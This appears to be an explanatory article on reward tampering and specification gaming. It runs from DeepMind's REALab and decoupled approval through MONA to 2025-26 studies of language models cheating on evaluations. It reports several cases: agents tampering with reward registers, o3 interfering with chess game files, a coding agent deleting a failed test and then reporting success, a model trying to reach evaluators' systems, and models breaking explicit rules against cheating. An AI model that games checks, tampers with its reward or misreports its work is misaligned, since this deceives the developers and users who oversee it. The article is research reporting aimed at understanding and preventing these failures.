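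In the April post, Krakovna and colleagues instead count tampering among the challenges of specification gaming, with their imaginary traffic system as the example. Five of REALab's six authors also worked on that post, so this probably reflects different purposes more than a disagreement. The two usages are compatible if the specification includes the machinery that delivers the reward. If it includes only the true reward function, an agent that carries off the blocks hasn't satisfied even the letter of the specification. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of the two papers on the forum LessWrong, they hoped to explain why the reply "but the agent maximized its given reward function" usually assumes the wrong framing.

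### An earlier proposal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), first released in 2019, had analysed a solution called current reward function optimization. It traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent imagines possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. Changing the function might bring the agent more reward later, but that extra reward doesn't raise the score under the current function.

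Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. The agent can also flip the reward for either object by stepping on a tile. A standard RL agent makes both objects valuable and collects them all.

Current reward function optimization removes the incentive to do this, but whether the agent resists correction depends on how it plans. If it anticipates how a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user, because its current function rewards rocks. If it plans as if its current function would govern all its future actions, it has no reason to resist correction and ends up gathering diamonds.

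Both versions need a reward function that they can use to evaluate imagined futures. In REALab, a two-block register holds only one number at a time, so it cannot pass such a function to an agent.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a different kind of feedback, in which a supervisor gives each action an approval score that already accounts for its long-term consequences. The agent can then pick the action with the highest score and ignore later rewards (a discount factor of 0), so it has no reason to cross the room to tamper. But if it is already next to a register, pushing a block can still raise the score for that push.

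The agent could describe each action and wait for a score before acting, so that the score would arrive before any tampering. A person would then have to keep up with the agent at every step. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other (the query action), and learns only from the answer.

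The guarantee needs an assumption about the corruption, since an agent can't learn anything if, say, every score comes back as 5. Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds a number to the score, and that this number depends on the state the agent ends up in but not on the query. They give a minimal example with two actions, which could stand for honest work and tampering. The true approval is 1 for honest work and 0 for tampering, and carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. If the agent tampers half the time, it observes these scores:

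| | Query: honest work | Query: tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Action: honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Action: tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

A standard agent always asks for feedback on the action it has just taken. It observes 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If the decoupled agent tampers half the time, it observes averages of 6 for honest work and 5 for tampering, so it learns to work honestly. If it tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, so the average for honest work is always 1 higher.

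The general proof is short for policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. After each answer, the agent makes the query action k more likely in proportion to the observed score. With δ for the true approval and c for the amount added, the expected update is

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)],

where π(k) is the probability of the query action and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The second term splits into a product because the agent draws the query independently of the action that causes the corruption. Its last factor is always 0, since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and making one more likely makes others less likely. Only the update for uncorrupted approval remains.

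In the example, if both actions are equally likely, the expected change in the log-odds of honest work is (6 − 5)/4 = 0.25, before multiplying by the learning rate. Without corruption it would also be (1 − 0)/4 = 0.25. For the standard agent it is (1 − 10)/4 = −2.25, which strongly favours tampering.

Q-learning needs an extra correction because the policy changes during training. When the agent tampers often, it also asks about tampering often, so inflated scores accumulate in its value estimate for tampering, even though each query is independent of the action at that step. Uesato and colleagues fix this by making larger updates for queries that the current policy rarely makes. They ran each version of the two-action example 100 times. The corrected version favoured honest work on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none without decoupling.

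### The Unlock Door experiment

The main test in REALab was the Unlock Door task. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent unlocks the door by standing on a sensor, and collecting the large apple ends the episode. The approval scores came from a neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards, and they were not designed to discourage tampering.

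Each result is an average over two training runs with different random seeds, and the researchers evaluated the trained agents over 5,000 episodes. They counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. In the table, "approval" agents ask about the action they take.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
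| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went for the registers and ignored the apples. The approval agents mostly collected apples, but tampered when their route took them past a register. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with secure rewards. That agent gained nothing from moving the blocks and presumably disturbed them by accident. Penalising a standard agent with a learned tampering detector did not solve the problem.

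The drop in tampering from 18 to 6 percent is well outside the variation between seeds, which was under 3 percent for these agents, though two seeds are few. The standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20 percent across three seeds, so the 78 percent figure is rough. The difference in return between 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to mean much. Most of the improvement in return over standard RL came from approval, with its built-in foresight, and decoupling then removed most of the remaining tampering.

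Decoupling did not reduce tampering in a second 3D task, Seek-Avoid. The researchers used an approval network trained to avoid tampering, and all the approval agents tampered in only 1 to 3 percent of episodes, with or without decoupling. Unlock Door is therefore the only 3D evidence that decoupling reduces tampering. In Seek-Avoid, decoupling raised the Q-learning agent's average return from 10.0 to 13.4, but with policy gradients the return was slightly lower with decoupling (13.7) than without it (14.4). Decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80 percent of the approver's return in all 1,000 small random CFMDPs, while the version without decoupling did so in 35 percent.

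### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that approval is accurate, and the experiments used a network to simulate it. Human supervisors would have to judge actions the agent never carried out, without seeing the results. They would also have to give a lot of feedback, since most agents trained for about 100 million steps.

The assumption about corruption is a more serious limit, and Uesato and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only when the query is about that same action. The personal assistant could easily take such actions. For example, persuading its user that addictive games are worthwhile would raise approval for recommending games but not for other actions.

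If tampering in the two-action example adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering, decoupling no longer protects against it. An agent that tampers half the time observes an average of 1 for honest work and 5 for tampering. Honest work has the higher average only if the agent tampers less than a tenth of the time. This fits the paper's suggestion that weaker guarantees may hold when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

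Tampering is also easier to avoid in REALab than in many real jobs. An agent in REALab can collect every apple without knowing that the registers exist, whereas an assistant has to understand and talk to its user to do its work, and the same skills would help it manipulate the user. In several experiments the researchers had to adjust the distance between registers and apples, because an agent that rarely came near a register never found out that it could tamper. Kumar and colleagues describe the platform as a "unit test", a basic check that software should pass before anyone relies on it. People should be very wary of deploying an agent that tampers in REALab, but an agent that passes might still tamper in the real world, where there are many more ways to do so.

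Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, raised another objection in his Alignment Newsletter. Decoupled approval keeps training from reinforcing tampering after the agent has tried it. In REALab each episode starts afresh, so the agent can try tampering and recover. But if a single action rewrites the source code of the reward function, not reinforcing that action afterwards doesn't undo the damage. Shah thought the method reasonable where each act of tampering has a small effect. He also liked that the supervisor doesn't have to recognise or punish tampering, only avoid rewarding it. He added that future systems may reason about an action before trying it, in which case removing the incentive might prevent even the first attempt.

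### Later work on tampering incentives

Uesato and Kumar returned to the idea with other co-authors in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Process-based feedback evaluates the steps an agent takes, while outcome-based feedback evaluates the result. They describe the 2020 algorithms as a particularly pure form of process-based feedback, because the feedback can't depend directly on outcomes. An assistant trained this way might still change its user's preferences, but the change wouldn't increase the reward for the action that caused it.

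Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on detecting tampering instead. Their 2023 paper, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, introduced four text datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success when the desired outcome hasn't occurred. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones without labelled examples of tampering. In one dataset, short programs try to steal or protect a diamond in a vault, and a program may remove the diamond while making the vault report that it is still there. Several techniques beat simple baselines on this dataset, but none did on a dataset of faulty functions that pass their tests.

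Roger and colleagues call measurement tampering a type of specification gaming, and cite the April post and the paper by Everitt and colleagues. They cite neither REALab nor decoupled approval, so their benchmarks address the same problem as the November work but don't build on that work. Their datasets are also fixed, and no agent in them learns to tamper.

The closest successor, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), also came from DeepMind. It combines "myopic optimization" with "non-myopic approval". The agent trains only on the immediate reward for each step, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. This is meant to stop agents from learning plans in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward later.

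In one test of MONA, an agent in a gridworld earned a reward of 1 for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent trained to plan far enough ahead obstructed the camera with one block, then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. In another test, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program. Ordinary RL led it to write tests that were correct but too easy, whereas the MONA version earned less reward in training and wrote better programs.

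Farquhar and colleagues cite decoupled approval as a similar approach with stronger assumptions and "more conceptual implementations". Their description of the implementations seems a little harsh, since the 2020 agents were neural networks in a 3D world and MONA's camera test is a small grid. Farquhar and colleagues don't cite REALab, and took the camera test from a 2015 design by Stuart Armstrong. DeepMind built REALab on one of its internal simulators, which may have limited REALab's use elsewhere.

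MONA keeps the 2020 idea of training an agent on approval without having it plan ahead, but doesn't separate the action the agent takes from the action being judged. In this respect it resembles the approval agents in Unlock Door that tampered whenever they passed a register. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding limitation, that MONA doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting its reward within a single step.

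Farquhar and colleagues also tested a way of producing approval that they call conceptually related to decoupled approval. After the agent's step, a frozen model completed the task, and the result served as approval for the step. The task was to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. The published version of decoupled approval doesn't play out the query action in this way, so the experiment shows a risk in a variant of the method. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer and not on what happens afterwards. The drawback, they expect, is that an agent trained with MONA would struggle to find anything as surprising to humans as AlphaGo's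 Move 37.

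## How the specification gaming post has been cited since 2020

In December 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief that introduced policymakers to specification gaming. It describes learning algorithms that achieve their objective by techniques "totally disconnected from what the operator wanted". Rudner and Toner retell the story of the circling boat and add one about a captive dolphin whose handler rewarded it with fish for bringing in rubbish. The dolphin stowed rubbish in a corner and tore off small pieces to get more fish. For further examples, they cite the list that Krakovna put on her personal blog in 2018, but they don't cite the April 2020 post.

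Even so, the DeepMind blog seems to have influenced the brief. The brief belongs to a series that sorts AI safety problems into robustness, assurance and specification, as Ortega and Maini did in the blog's first post. Rudner and Toner also thank Maini in their acknowledgments.

Rudner and Toner disagree with the post about which cases matter most. The post took simulator bugs seriously, but they write that engineers usually notice these well before deployment. They want policymakers to worry more about slow failures that appear only at scale, such as a recommendation system that maximises time spent on a site and ends up promoting extremist content to some users. The difference is smaller than it looks, since the post's imaginary traffic system also fails because of an assumption that nobody tested.

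Several later papers cite the post itself, including Roger and colleagues' 2023 work on measurement tampering. In May 2026, *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* repeated the post's definition almost word for word and called the post "the most comprehensive treatment" of the subject, though it is a short introduction. The same month, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, cited the post for the term and for the observation that RL agents commonly exploit flawed evaluation functions during training.

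Two more papers from 2026 cite the post. The subtitle of *Building to the Test*, "Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested", reads like a paraphrase of the definition of specification gaming. *CheatBench* is a benchmark for what its title calls "reward gaming" in AI agents.

### Goal misgeneralisation

According to the April post, an agent's creativity produces a desirable solution if the specification is right. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, October 2022) describes an exception called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not carry over as intended, so it competently pursues the wrong goal. Two of the four DeepMind researchers who wrote the 2022 piece had worked on the April post.

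In their main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training it shares the environment with an expert that always visits them in the correct order, and it learns that following the expert earns reward. When an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order replaces the expert, the agent follows it and keeps collecting negative reward, even though it can observe that reward.

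The reward function was correct throughout, but "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other agent" earned the same reward in every training episode, so the reward didn't favor either goal. A rough way to tell the two failures apart is to check how well the agent scores on the reward its designers wrote. The boat in the lagoon scored well, though its designers were unhappy with the result, while the sphere agent scores badly.

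The failure can also occur without RL. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. Gopher had to ask for the unknown values before answering. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a redundant question, such as "What's 6?"

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the accompanying paper, classes the problem as a robustness failure. The blog's original scheme puts specification gaming under a different heading, but the boundary between the two depends on how much "specification" covers. The April post included the training environment, so someone could say that DeepMind's researchers misspecified the sphere task by always providing a trustworthy expert. The 2022 post avoids this by describing specification gaming more narrowly, as exploiting a poor choice of what the system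 is rewarded for.

Shah and colleagues are most concerned about a more advanced case. They imagine one system that does what its designers intend, and another that has an undesired goal but knows that its designers will penalise it for revealing that goal. Both behave identically in training, so even a specification that rewards only intended behaviour could produce either.

Later authors kept the distinction but classified some cases differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts goal misgeneralisation with "goal misspecification", for which it cites Rudner and Toner's brief. Unlike the April post, it says that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of misgeneralisation. The reasoning is presumably that an agent which comes to value the reward signal itself has learned a goal that matches the intended one only while the signal is intact.

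### Specification gaming and reward hacking

"Reward hacking" is an older term than "specification gaming." *Semantic Reward Collapse* traces it to Dario Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and treats the two as related but separate. In this usage, reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a reward function, while specification gaming can exploit any part of a stated objective.

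Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say that people sometimes call specification gaming "reward hacking", and in a footnote they distinguish two uses of that term. Some researchers use it only for exploiting rewards during RL training. Others use it for exploiting any evaluation function, even after training. The difference matters for language models because a chatbot or coding agent usually gets no reward while it works for a user. To avoid the ambiguity, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call what they measure "deployment-time specification gaming". They count actions that score highly on an evaluation function but that the model's developers or users did not intend.

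Other researchers use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" interchangeably. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines reward hacking in its research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* as what happens when "optimising for proxy objectives leads to highly undesirable policies". The agenda's examples include a chess study by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, but Palisade's title for the study uses "specification gaming".

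The meaning of "reward hacking" has also widened. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the reward hacking test run by Gray Swan, a security company, includes crossing boundaries that an agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. In the terms of DeepMind's October 2020 paper, that would be a side effect. One group's "reward hacking rate" may therefore include behaviour that another group's rate leaves out, so comparisons between models are safest within a single study.

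### Language models that game their tasks

Palisade's chess experiment, published in 2025 as *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, is probably the closest language-model counterpart to the boat race. Palisade told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them, and gave them access to the computer running the game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the game's files or software in 88 percent of its runs and never won by normal play. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36 percent of 123 runs.

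Both are reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that two models without this training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried such workarounds only after a hint that normal play would fail. The paper describes the chess result as evidence of what a model does when it can't achieve its goal honestly. The result is much weaker evidence about tasks that a model could finish honestly.

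Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues wanted a broader measure, so they built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In the data entry setting, the model has to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. According to the prompt, a loose check will look for a correctly formatted answer to every task. The model has gamed the specification if it passes the check with an invented answer and doesn't mention the missing description. In the sales setting, the model can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

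Other settings compare two conditions. In one setting, a customer service model has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. If it left out the link for 40 percent of angry customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, its gaming rate would be 30 percent. Taking the difference avoids counting accidental omissions as gaming.

All the leading models the researchers tested gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To find out whether reinforcement learning (RL) contributes, the researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models, in which developers had trained the second model from the first. The second model gamed more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning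 of RL-trained models.

Averaged across the pairs, gaming rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The researchers suggest that the rise may have been larger in coding because much of the RL training used coding tasks. The training data included mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check, so the models may have learned to satisfy checks in general.

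More reasoning during the task had a weaker effect. All the models gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

These settings are designed to tempt models into gaming, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 percent. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the tests were converted.

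### Whether more capable models game more

The newest results don't support the prediction that more capable models will cheat more often. That prediction is the simplest version of a forecast by Krakovna and colleagues, who expected specification problems to become more challenging as AI systems grew more capable.

Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others that Faisal reports.

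| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, has the lowest cheating rate. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models, so that difference could reflect size as well as age. The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of the models with the lowest rates is uncertain, but this imprecision is far too small to explain the gap between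 4 and 63 percent.

AISI reached a similar conclusion with a different test. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system while following set rules. An automated monitor checked the record of each attempt for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks the details of a model's training, including training meant to align it, have a large influence on this rate.

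The post's argument was more careful than the simple forecast, because it compared a very good algorithm with a poorer one on the same slightly wrong specification. AI companies change both the algorithm and the specification between models, and they have been trying to train models not to cheat. The four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested come closer to the post's comparison, and in those pairs the model with more RL always gamed more. The researchers also noticed that some models without RL weren't capable enough to get to the point in the data entry task where they could cheat.

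Even so, the pairs don't isolate the effect of ability, because RL may both make a model better at tasks and teach it to aim for the score. The evidence supports a conditional version of the forecast, in which gaming grows with RL unless developers work to reduce it. Gray Swan's low rates suggest that they can reduce it substantially.

The forecast also concerns how models cheat, and a model that cheats rarely might still do so in more intricate ways that are harder to catch. AISI gives an example from an evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and it set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems. Low measured rates may also understate how often some models cheat, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues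 found that models sometimes remark that they are being evaluated.

### When a model breaks a stated rule

The April post attributes gaming to a misspecified task. That explanation fits the boat well, because nobody had specified that it should finish the race. It fits less obviously when a language model has been instructed not to cheat.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested such instructions on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no rule about cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. He then told the models to solve each task legitimately, and in a third version of the prompt he listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent without a rule to 8.5 percent with the strictest prompt. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt,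 and four models cheated more with a prompt against cheating than without one.

Cheating fell by about three quarters, which is what we would expect from the post if the original prompt had left something out. The remaining 8.5 percent is harder to explain this way because the rule was in the prompt. Those models violated the literal specification, so by the post's definition they weren't gaming it.

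On one reading, the post's explanation still holds, but the faulty specification is in training rather than in the prompt. A language model's developers specify one task through the rewards they use in training, and a user later specifies another in words. If training rewarded answers that passed a check by improper means, the first specification was wrong, and a later prompt may not fully undo what the model learned. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the case of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic said wrote code tailored to particular tests partly because its RL training had rewarded doing so.

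On the other reading, the user's rule is part of the specification and the fault lies in the model. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out. On this view, the model has learned a goal, such as passing the check, and pursues it even when the user has forbidden that. This looks more like goal misgeneralisation than specification gaming. Some cases may be misunderstandings, since models that admitted to an action often said to AISI that the rules allowed it.

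*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some support to the second reading. In its experiment, groups of agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. That label makes it fairly clear that the cheat isn't wanted, so a gap in the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

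The training explanation still better explains where the habit comes from, but almost any bad behaviour can be traced to some reward that failed to discourage it. If every failure counts as misspecification, the term no longer distinguishes between causes. This problem didn't arise in the post, because its agents had only the specification they trained on.

The two readings also imply different fixes. A user can add a missing rule to a prompt, but the developer has to correct a habit learned in training. AISI calls training models not to cheat the more fundamental fix, but says it may not be easy, since people reported this behaviour in leading models more than a year earlier. Developers often find a cheat and then fix the training task that rewarded it. AISI warns in its research agenda that this is likely to leave the cheats that are harder to catch.
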